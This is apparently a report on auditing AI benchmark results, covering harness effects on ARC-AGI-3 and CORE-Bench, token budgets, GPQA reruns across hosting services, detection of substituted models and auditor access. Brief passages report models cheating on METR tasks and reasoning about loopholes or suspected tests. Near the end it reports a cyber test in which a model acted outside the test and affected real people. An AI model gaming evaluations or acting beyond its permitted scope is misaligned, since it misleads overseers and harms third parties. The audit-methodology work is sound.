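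The effect of counting cheating as success doesn't cancel out in that way, because it multiplied GPT-5.4's horizon by 2.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol's by at least 24. If newer models generally cheat more or are closer to the top of the suite, this rule would make progress look faster as well as each model stronger. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, but an auditor checking a claimed doubling time should calculate it both with cheating counted as success and with it counted as failure.

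The other analysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

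Even a sound horizon on METR's tasks may overstate what a model can do in ordinary work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared projected METR horizons with the length of tasks that OpenAI's models complete for its own staff. At 80% reliability, Naam projected a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate, which works out to about 12 minutes. Naam derived the 26.7 hours from a general capability index, not from METR's own tests, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Its direction agrees with OpenAI's finding that its models do worse on real tasks from employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite.

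## Two agent tests in which the harness decided the result

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that test how well an AI system learns something unfamiliar. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that makes the test, recorded 99.9% with one harness and 62.7% with another. In December 2025 a Princeton team had found that its standard harness made a model look much weaker than it was. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, but 78% after the team switched harnesses.

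### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the foundation's games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reactions don't help. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them completed. It published 25 games and keeps 55 "semi-private" ones to test companies' models.

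The score depends on how many actions the player uses as well as how far it gets. If the median successful person finished level $l$ in $h_l$ actions and the model took $a_l$, the level score is

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2.$$

Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the fifth has five times the weight of the first. Suppose people need 10 actions on every level. A model takes 10 on each of the first two levels and 20 on each of the next two, and never finishes the fifth. Its score for the game is

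$$\frac{1(1) + 2(1) + 3(0.25) + 4(0.25)}{15} \approx 32\%,$$

although it finished four levels out of five. A score of 62.7% therefore doesn't mean that Astra failed 37% of the games.

### What the adapter adds

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model can carry visible notes from one turn to the next, and it decides what to write in them. The second harness, the Provider Adapter, uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, one feature preserves the model's private reasoning between turns in a form outsiders can't read, and the other, compaction, summarises a long conversation so that the model can continue it.

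OpenAI had argued for both features two months earlier. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

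François Chollet, a co-founder of the foundation, replied that companies could not use harnesses built for the benchmark but could use general API settings open to all customers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" if companies use different settings and asked them to report their settings and costs clearly.

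### Reasoning effort and cost

The foundation ran Astra on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort (costs are rounded to the nearest $100):

| Effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
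| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels, 62.7% from max and 99.9% from high. Comparing them understates the harness's effect at high effort, where the gap is 45 points. The gap is 36 points at max effort and 80 points at low effort.

Reasoning effort affected results greatly with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter. An auditor who varied it in only one harness would reach the wrong conclusion about the other. Oddly, Astra did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with low reasoning. The foundation doesn't explain this, but one possibility is that a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible notes, which the harness keeps.

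ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so the variation between runs is unmeasured, and the differences of one to three points among the adapter scores may be luck. OpenAI reports the best score at any effort level. A draft it sent to journalists gave 98.6%, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. That is the adapter score at max effort.

The better harness was also cheaper. The 99.9% run cost about $340 per game over 55 games, and the 62.7% run cost about $475. The foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. All 12 model runs exceeded the $10,000 limit per run in the foundation's testing policy.

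### What each score supports

The 99.9% result supports the claim that Astra can solve these games when a developer turns on two documented API features. Astra can also solve them efficiently: ARC Prize found that, with the adapter at max effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

Astra's score of 62.7% is better for comparing models than its score of 99.9%. The results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 99.9% for Astra beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. According to a footnote, Astra ran with two changed settings, but the other two scores come from the Standard harness. TNW, which had reported the same comparison in its launch coverage, later pointed out that the like-for-like scores for the two OpenAI models are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol.

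The comparison with Opus 5 must also account for reasoning effort. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that the foundation tested that model only at high effort because it had little time. Astra's Standard score at high effort is 54.8%, so its lead is about 25 points rather than 70. Even this is approximate, since the two companies' "high" settings may not represent the same amount of reasoning.

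OpenAI's July comparison had a similar flaw. The Decoder compared Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Sol's score came from the public games and Opus 5's from the semi-private ones. It isn't clear which company this favoured, because the public games are easier according to the foundation's paper but harder according to its current testing policy.

Sol used the same two features in July and reached only 38.3%, on the public games, so the harness alone does not explain Astra's 99.9%. The score also does not show that Astra has artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the foundation defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. The foundation does not claim that Astra has AGI, because the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike most of the real world.

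### Claude Opus 4.5 and the Princeton harness

CORE-Bench gives an agent the code and data from a published paper in computer science, social science or medicine. In the hardest version, the agent has to install the necessary software, run the code and answer questions about the results. Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) team tested many models on CORE-Bench with CORE-Agent, a harness the team had built to swap models while keeping everything else the same.

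About a week after HAL published its scores for Opus 4.5, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, told the team that the model did far better in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. The team spent three days checking his results and published them in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* in December 2025. Together with HAL's leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, it gives these scores before any correction of the grading:

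| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

With CORE-Agent, the older Opus 4.1 led Opus 4.5 by 9 points. With Claude Code it trailed by 36.

The percentages imply 45 tasks, and HAL ran each of these configurations once. Opus 4.5 solved 35 tasks with Claude Code and 19 with the other harness, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Opus 4.1 solved 19 with Claude Code and 23 with the other. Even if its two runs differed on only four tasks, chance alone would give all four to either harness one time in eight. The evidence that Claude Code made Opus 4.1 worse is therefore weak, but there is good evidence that it did not help every model as much as it helped Opus 4.5.

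The HAL team didn't know why the effect differed. It suggested that Anthropic had tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. An auditor could test the second explanation by removing those instructions and rerunning both Opus models. Reasoning length might also explain the difference. HAL capped reasoning at 4,096 tokens for Claude models even at its "high" setting, and the leaderboard doesn't list an effort level for the Claude Code runs.

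### Correct answers marked wrong

Carlini also found that the grading program was rejecting good answers. To allow for rounding and random variation, the benchmark's makers had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval. For three runs with mean $\bar x$ and standard deviation $s$, the usual formula gives

$$\bar x \pm 4.30\, s\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{3}} \approx \bar x \pm 5.0\,s.$$

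If the code gives exactly the same result every time, $s$ is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. An agent that got 0.83120001 on its computer would then fail if the makers got 0.8312 on theirs.

Other questions were ambiguous, and the program accepted only one reading. Opus 4.5 sometimes used a correct method that the makers hadn't expected. One task had become impossible because the paper's code downloaded data from a web address that no longer worked.

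The team read Opus 4.5's answers to eight affected tasks, marked them all correct and removed the impossible task. This raised the score from 35 of 45 to 42 of 44, or 95%. The number of passes rose by only seven, so either the removed task or one of the eight must already have counted as a pass. The two remaining failures were genuine. The agent couldn't resolve a conflict between software packages in one and picked out the wrong results in the other.

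These faults had gone unnoticed because the best agents scored only about 20% when the benchmark was new. A tiny rounding difference can't affect the score of an agent that fails to run the code at all. The HAL team concluded that people should check the last unsolved tasks on any benchmark by hand, since many remain unsolved because of grading bugs.

Manual checking makes the models harder to compare, because the leaderboard shows a corrected score only for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. The other models keep their automatic grades, and some of them may also have given correct answers that the program rejected. Comparing 95% with Opus 4.1's 51% would therefore mix changes of model, harness and grader. The 78% is the fairer figure to compare with 51%, because both were graded automatically.

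### Shared or tailored?

With a shared harness, an auditor knows that one model did not win because someone gave it better software. The foundation also prefers a shared harness because a harness can contain its designers' own ideas about how to solve the test, in which case the score partly measures the designers. In early trials reported in *ARC-AGI-3*, a harness called Duke raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another game. Neither game was among the three that the harness designers had been given, so the example mainly shows that the help was uneven, although the foundation took it as evidence that such harnesses don't carry over to new games.

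The argument for a tailored harness is that people use each model with software that suits it. OpenAI recommends that evaluators comparing models use the settings it deploys in its own products, because these best match real use. This argument is sound for claims about what one model can do but weaker for comparisons between models, because each company would choose the conditions for its own model and could keep improving them until the score looked good.

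A shared harness can also be unfair. If one company trains its models to rely on retained reasoning and another doesn't, a harness that discards the reasoning handicaps only the first company's models. OpenAI and the foundation had a similar dispute. According to The Decoder, they disagreed about whether the official test had used an older style of interface for OpenAI's model that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had. The human testers had no scratch pad, but they could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier.

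Princeton's team designed HAL on the assumption that models and harnesses were only loosely connected, so one harness could serve every model. The team changed its mind after the Opus 4.5 result and said it was considering harnesses suited to particular models and suggestions from outside. It also asked AI companies to disclose the harness behind every score, which most did not do. It expects models and harnesses to become more closely connected, because a company can train a model to work with its own harness, which outside developers can't do.

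Part of the disagreement comes from using "tailored" both for harnesses that suit a particular model and for harnesses that suit a particular test. Claude Code and the Provider Adapter suit one company's models but contain nothing about the benchmark. CORE-Agent was the same for every model but was built for CORE-Bench. Chollet's rule against benchmark-specific harnesses would allow Claude Code and might well exclude CORE-Agent. Princeton's Generalist Agent was tailored to neither a model nor a test, and Opus 4.5 scored only 33% with it, according to HAL's page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*.

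To check a claim that compares models, the auditor can run every model in the shared harness and again in the best general-purpose harness its developer offers, then report both sets of scores. ARC Prize now labels and publishes the two sets separately. If the same model leads in both, the choice of harness doesn't affect the claim. If the order changes, the auditor should say which model leads under which conditions. For a claim about what one model can do, a result from a tailored harness is enough, as long as the harness doesn't supply the solution.

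### How many tokens is enough?

An agent's result also depends on its token budget, which limits how long it can work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found the 59% improvement in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens, so a 59% gain would bring it to about 15.6 steps. Performance rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the budget and had not levelled off at 100 million tokens. Increasing the budget required no technical skill from the operator.

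A score from a curve that is still rising is a lower bound because the test records an unfinished run as a failure. Let $\kappa_i$ be the number of tokens that run $i$ needs to reach a solution, with $\kappa_i = \infty$ if it never would. The score at budget $t$ is the share of the $N$ runs that finish in time:

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t).$$

Raising the token budget $t$ can add successes but can't remove any. Suppose three of ten runs solve a task within 10 million tokens, two more would need 40 million, and the other five would never solve it. The score is 30% at 10 million tokens and 50% at 50 million. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million could conclude that the model would succeed at least 30% of the time with a larger budget, but not that it would still fail 70% of the time.

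This reasoning assumes that a correct answer counts even if the model later replaces it. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues scored runs this way in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most of their tests. The largest drop was on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse. A set of runs can also score above the model's true success rate at that budget by chance.

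More tokens don't always help. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models much larger budgets than usual on five tests:

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
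| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The HealthBench result is the clearest evidence of a plateau, because the budget rose more than 600-fold there but less than doubled on SWE-Bench Pro. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

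An auditor can look for a plateau in the saved logs without running anything again. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the full budget with the score at half of it and convert the difference to points per tenfold increase:

$$g = \frac{S(t) - S(t/2)}{\log_{10} 2}.$$

They treat a $g$ below 1 point as a plateau. If a model scores 40% at 25 million tokens and 43% at 50 million, $g$ is about 10, so the test stopped too early to show the model's limit. A flat curve isn't conclusive either, because a time limit or a poor harness can flatten it.

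How the model uses its tokens also affects its score. On Humanity's Last Exam, one long run solved 42% of the questions on average, while ten short runs with the same total number of tokens solved 61% at least once. With feedback on whether each answer was right, further attempts added 25 points, compared with 9 without it. These higher scores are realistic for code that a user can test, and for an attacker who can see whether a break-in worked. They are less realistic for a user who doesn't already know the answer, who could not give such feedback or tell which of ten answers was right.

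### Budgets and the speed of progress

A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the tokens an agent needed rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' 80% time horizon on cybersecurity tasks from about 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so estimated progress over the past year was about 60% faster at the higher limit.

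AISI still keeps the limit of 2.5 million tokens for one of its measures. Without the limit, recent models solve so many of the tasks that the institute can't calculate a time horizon. The low limit allows consistent comparison over time but understates what the models can do, which is the same trade-off as with a shared harness.

*ARC-AGI-3* also limits actions, ending a run once the model has used five times the human number of actions on a level. The foundation calls the effect on scores negligible, because a level finished that slowly would earn at most 4% credit. But a model stopped on the second level never gets to try the later ones, which carry most of the scoring weight, so a model that starts slowly could lose much more.

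AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that a run at the institute's limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, but repeating such runs across many tasks is expensive. About 8% of the institute's tasks needed more than 10 million tokens, so an auditor checking a claim that a model can't carry out some attack should spend the money on the hardest tasks first. If the success rate is still rising with the token budget when the money runs out, the result can't support that claim.

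## Epoch AI's reruns of a science test across prompts and hosting services

GPQA Diamond, the 198-question science test, covers biology, physics and chemistry at a level that is difficult even for specialists. The best models have nearly solved it. In November 2026 OpenRouter's *GPQA Diamond* listed Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 96.5%. (OpenRouter is a company that passes users' requests on to many hosting services.)

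Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared its own GPQA Diamond results with the scores developers had published. It used the best model it had tested from each of eight developers.

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | 3.2 |
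| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | 3.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 2.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | 2.7 |

Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used one from another evaluator that Mistral had endorsed.

For each model, Epoch ran a z-test, which divides the difference between the two scores by the standard error of that difference. None of the eight differences was statistically significant, and the smallest p-value was 0.32.

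This is good evidence against large exaggeration, but the comparison could easily miss a small one. A developer's score had to differ from Epoch's by 4 to 6 points to be significant. The standard errors also include variation from the choice of questions, which should mostly cancel out because both sides used the same 198. Six of the seven developers that published a score reported a higher one than Epoch found, and the seven scores averaged 1.1 points above Epoch's. That could be chance, or developers may have chosen slightly favourable settings.

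The comparison covers only one model per developer, and Epoch AI's result for an older model did differ from the developer's. Anthropic reported 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs, with an uncertainty of 3 points. Epoch AI attributed the gap to different settings but couldn't identify which, because evaluators often don't publish their prompt and temperature.

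### Four versions of one test

The questions and options in GPQA Diamond are fixed, but evaluators usually write their own code to run them. Epoch AI compared four public versions in an article for its newsletter:

| Version | What the prompt asks for | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness | Step-by-step reasoning, with no set format for the answer | 0 (for models reached through an API) |
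| OpenAI's simple-evals | Step-by-step reasoning, then a last line giving the letter | 0.5 |
| Groq's openbench | A last line giving the letter | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | The letter of the final answer | 1 |

They also differ in the system message, a general instruction that comes before the question. Openbench's message describes the model as a helpful assistant, simple-evals varies the message by model, and the other two have none. A fifth version, UK Government BEIS's *GPQA*, written for Inspect, instructs the model to reply with only the letter of its answer. This could lower the score of a model that reasons in its visible answer, but probably matters less for one that reasons separately beforehand.

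Epoch ran OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss at high reasoning effort with different prompts and temperatures. Its average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. For a single run near the middle of that range, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.77 \times 0.23}{198}} \approx 3.0 \text{ points}.$$

The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 4.2 points, so the 95% interval for a 6-point gap is roughly −2 to +14 points.

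A paired comparison could be more sensitive, since every run used the same questions. The six-point gap is 12 questions, and it would be significant if the two settings gave different results on no more than 38 of the 198. But 74% and 80% are the lowest and highest of several scores, which makes a gap of this size more likely by chance. Epoch also saw about as much variation when it repeated runs with a single version of the test. The prompt and temperature may still have a small effect, but we can't distinguish it from noise with these results.

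Epoch notes that prompts mattered more for earlier models, as the FormatSpread experiments also found. For current reasoning models on a simple test like this one, it believes the prompt typically has little effect.

### The same weights from different companies

Large open-weight models need expensive hardware, so most evaluators use a hosting service's API instead of running the models themselves. Epoch reran the test, changing only the hosting service. It tested five models, including gpt-oss-120B, Qwen3 and GLM-4.6, and averaged four runs for each combination of model and service. OpenRouter paid for the runs on its platform, though Epoch kept editorial control.

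Every model's score depended on the service, though by more for some models than for others. Epoch found several causes:

- Some services refused requests because too many had arrived in a short time (rate limiting). This particularly affected GLM-4.6 when Epoch reached it through OpenRouter, and it substantially lowered the scores of the services involved.
- Some returned empty or unfinished answers even though the model had not reached its token limit.
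- Some had a lower output limit than they advertised, so they cut off long answers.
- Amazon Bedrock did not receive the reasoning-effort setting from OpenRouter, so gpt-oss performed the same at low, medium and high effort.
- A few requests ran past the ten-minute time limit, and occasionally a model repeated itself until it ran out of tokens.

Epoch left out services whose stated output limit was too low for the test. Gpt-oss-120B needs more than 32,000 tokens for some GPQA Diamond questions, which ruled out several companies.

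### Should an error count as a wrong answer?

Epoch retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as wrong if it still failed. Under this rule, a model that would score 80% without errors scores 40% if half of its requests still fail for reasons unrelated to the question. A low score may therefore be a poor measure of how well the model answers when the service works. For the scores on its public benchmarking page, Epoch normally reruns a test until no errors remain.

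An auditor can't always fix this by leaving out the failed questions. Suppose a model gets 144 of 160 easier questions right and 16 of 40 harder ones, for a true score of 80%. The harder questions need long answers, and the service cuts all of them off. Counting the unfinished answers as wrong gives 72%, but leaving them out gives 90%. Leaving out questions that failed because of rate limits is less of a problem, because those failures don't usually depend on how hard the question is.

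An auditor checking a claim about the model should raise the output limit or change services and rerun the affected questions. If the claim is about a hosting service, the auditor should count failures, because a customer would also get no answer, but report rate-limit errors separately, since they can depend on the account type and how fast the test sends requests.

The API format can also affect scores. Epoch reports that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, found a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a customer-service test, between its own API format and the standard one that most services accept. An auditor who uses the standard format for every model may think the comparison is fair while underestimating some models.

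### Comparing a service with a trusted copy

Epoch found that hosting services had more trouble with the newer GLM-4.6 than with established models such as Qwen3. Developers and hosting companies often fix such faults in the weeks or months after a model's release, but evaluators want to publish results as soon as it comes out.

The same kinds of fault were still common in August 2026, when Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, began comparing hosting services with copies of the models it runs itself. On a set of hard reasoning questions, the services with the tightest output limits scored half the reference score or less with GLM-5.2. On a test of software tool use, some services scored 22% with gpt-oss-120B, compared with 37% for the reference copy. Most services matched the reference for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and DeepSeek's own service scored slightly above it.

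The lowest-scoring services for GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120B produced roughly half as many tokens as the reference, so counting tokens is an easy way to check a service. If answers are much shorter than expected, or are not longer at high reasoning effort than at low, the service may be cutting them off or ignoring the reasoning setting.

Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* counts a service as matching the reference if the service's 95% confidence interval includes the reference score. This criterion is weaker than an equivalence test because erratic results widen the interval, which makes it easier to pass. The company also favours difficult questions that expose faults, so the gaps from the reference score may be larger than customers would notice on ordinary tasks.

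Developers also have a reason to run these checks, because a badly configured service makes their model look worse. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes how Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, investigated complaints about low scores. Many came from people using the wrong decoding parameters, so Moonshot fixed the temperature at 1.0 and top-p at 0.95 for its reasoning mode. It then found widespread differences between its own API and other companies' APIs. Before running any benchmark, Moonshot's public test suite now checks whether a service enforces the right parameters. The full suite takes about 15 hours on two eight-processor servers.

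### Is it the right model?

A hosting company could also save money by serving a smaller model, or a compressed copy, under the original name. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried several simple ways to detect this:

- Asking the model what it is. Models usually gave their family and developer, but their answers about size and compression were unreliable. A hidden instruction could also make other models claim to be Llama.
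- Comparing benchmark scores. A compressed copy of Llama-3-70B scored 33.2% on GPQA Diamond, and the original scored 29.6%.
- Training a classifier to tell their writing apart. It was right about half the time, no better than guessing.
- Comparing greedy answers word for word. Over 100 prompts, answers from hosting services never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies, so this test would accuse honest companies too.

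Statistical tests compare many answers at once. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) asks whether a service's answers and those of a trusted copy could come from the same distribution. One version, which Cai and colleagues used, counts how many token positions two answers to the same prompt have in common. If $x$ and $x'$ are answers from the trusted copy, $y$ and $y'$ are answers from the service, and $k$ is the number of matching positions, the distance between the two sources is

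$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)].$$

Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match in 20 positions on average, two from the service match in 18, and an answer from the trusted copy matches one from the service in 15. The distance is 20 + 18 − (2 × 15) = 8. It would be zero if the distributions were identical. To find out whether 8 could be due to chance, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two groups and recalculates the distance.

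A significant difference doesn't necessarily mean a less accurate model. In *Ventor-QTest*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked seven services running DeepSeek V4 Flash to choose digits at random. They sent each of 12 prompts 50 times and compared the choices with the probabilities from DeepSeek's own API. The test costs about a third of a cent per service at DeepSeek's prices. DeepSeek's own service passed and the other six failed, yet all seven scored between 69.7% and 74.7% on GPQA Diamond, with overlapping confidence intervals.

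Services with similar GPQA scores can still differ on other work. On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench, the same services succeeded between 37% and 60% of the time. DigitalOcean scored lowest, but 47 of its 56 failures were timeouts, so slow service may explain its score better than an altered model.

### Catching an occasional substitute

Detection is harder if a company sends only some requests to a cheaper model. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, look for individual answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to write. The auditor runs a copy of that model and calculates, for an answer of $L$ tokens,

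$$z = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{L}(s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{L}\sigma_t^2}}.$$

Here $s_t$ is the surprise of token $t$ (minus the logarithm of its probability), and $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the mean and variance the surprise would have if the model chose the token at that point. An answer with a total surprise of 130 has a $z$ of 4 if the expected total is 90 and the standard deviation is 10.

The auditor doesn't know the service's temperature, so the method picks the temperature that brings the whole batch's scores closest to zero overall. It then counts the answers whose $z$ is still above 3. Mei and colleagues generated answers under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, with different temperatures, system messages and repetition penalties. They set the threshold at the highest count that honest services would normally produce.

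They tested 26 ordinary services that they considered honest, using 200 requests per audit. The false-alarm rate never exceeded 7%. When they replaced 10% of the answers with another model's, the method detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and type of request. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took a few minutes of computing.

API-TAIL has clear gaps. It almost never detected the previous version of Qwen in long answers from Alibaba's own platform, even when a quarter of them were substitutes. Services running heavily compressed copies passed when answers were short. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) also found that detecting compression depends on the model and the questions. In 79% to 99% of audits, API-TAIL flagged a service that openly adds its own system message. A positive result is therefore a reason to ask the company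 about its settings, but it doesn't prove fraud. *KBF* (2026), which describes a similar test, notes that falsely accusing a company has serious consequences.

API-TAIL requires the model's weights, so auditors can't use it on closed models. If another company resells a closed model, an auditor can compare the reseller's answers with those from the developer's API. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) did this and found that one unofficial seller's "GPT-5" gave statistically different answers from OpenAI's on GPQA. But if the auditor suspects the developer's own API, they may have no trusted copy to compare it with.

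A dishonest company can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. Cai and colleagues consider the strongest defence to be a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that can prove which software and weights it is running. In their test with 64 simultaneous requests, it reduced output by less than 3%. But the hosting company has to install and offer it, so an auditor can't impose this check from outside.

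### OpenAI's API and ChatGPT

Even when an API serves the right model, scores measured through it may not describe the product that most people use. In August 2026, *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* compared GPT-5.3 Instant through OpenAI's API with logged-out ChatGPT, where it was the default model. ChatGPT adds features such as its own system message and moderation. The researchers asked 198 questions from BBQ, the social-bias test, and 203 from SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test, repeating each question three times in every condition.

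| Test | Web search | API | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Off | 81.9% | 79.1% |
| BBQ | On | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench | Off | 88.5% | 85.9% |
| SafetyBench | On | 80.6% | 84.4% |

On SafetyBench, the API scored higher than ChatGPT without web search and lower with it. Both gaps were statistically significant before correction for multiple comparisons, but neither gap on BBQ was. Turning on search lowered accuracy in every case. The drop was larger for the API, and that difference remained significant after correction.

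Much of the disagreement between individual answers was ordinary noise. On BBQ without search, API and ChatGPT answers to the same question differed 13% of the time, but two API answers differed 9% of the time and two ChatGPT answers 10%. There were just six refusals, on four BBQ questions, and three of those questions were refused in only one of three identical runs.

The study covers one model during one week, and logged-in users may get different results. An auditor checking a claim about ChatGPT should test ChatGPT itself, with search both on and off. This is harder than using the API. The researchers had to automate a web browser, spread their requests across different internet addresses and add delays between them.

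## What access auditors get, and which rules and agreements grant it

Anyone with an account can rerun a test through a company's public API, and many of the reruns described so far used only that or a downloaded copy of the model. Other checks depend on something that only the developer can supply, such as the raw reasoning that OpenAI gave METR for GPT-5.6 Sol. Each kind of access lets an auditor answer a different question:

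| What the auditor needs | What the auditor can't test without it |
|---|---|
| A fixed model version | Whether a score moved because of a setting or because the company changed the model |
| Control of decoding parameters | Whether a result holds at other temperatures, including the developer's |
| The original prompts and grading code | Whether the reported number is reproducible, and whether the grader rejected correct answers |
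| The output and grade for every item | Whether a small lead is significant in a paired comparison, and whether another judge would grade the same answers differently |
| Versions with safeguards on and off | Whether a model that fails a dangerous task lacks the ability or only refuses |
| Reasoning traces | Whether the model's reasoning mentions a loophole or a suspected test |
| Enough queries | How often rare failures happen, and whether a claim holds across a large configuration set |
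| Time before release | Whether the claim is sound before the company acts on it |

Auditors can partly work around some of these gaps. For example, an auditor without the developer's prompts can write new ones, but may then be unable to explain why the score differs from the reported one, as happened to Epoch AI with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. There is no substitute for the item-level results of the developer's own run. Releasing them to an auditor should take little work, because evaluation software usually saves them.

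Query limits can make an audit take weeks. The hypothetical audit of 12 configurations needed 30,000 calls per model, which would take a month at 1,000 calls a day. Time before release is also scarce. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that invites companies to submit models for government review 30 days before release. The Next Web reported that an earlier draft had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. Thirty days is enough for an evaluation like METR's, which takes one to two weeks, and leaves some time to repair a broken task and rerun it. But the order covers only government review, so it gives other auditors no access.

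An auditor testing whether a system's safeguards work needs the version customers get, with the safeguards switched on. Brundage and colleagues argue that the auditor also needs a version without safeguards to find out how dangerous the system would be if they failed. One such version is a "helpful-only" model, which developers train to follow instructions without refusing.

Testing with safeguards off can cause harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's cyber safeguards were off, and the institute had left internet access on, as it normally did at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model acted outside the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer gives models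 internet access by default in its cyber tests.

### How much developers disclose

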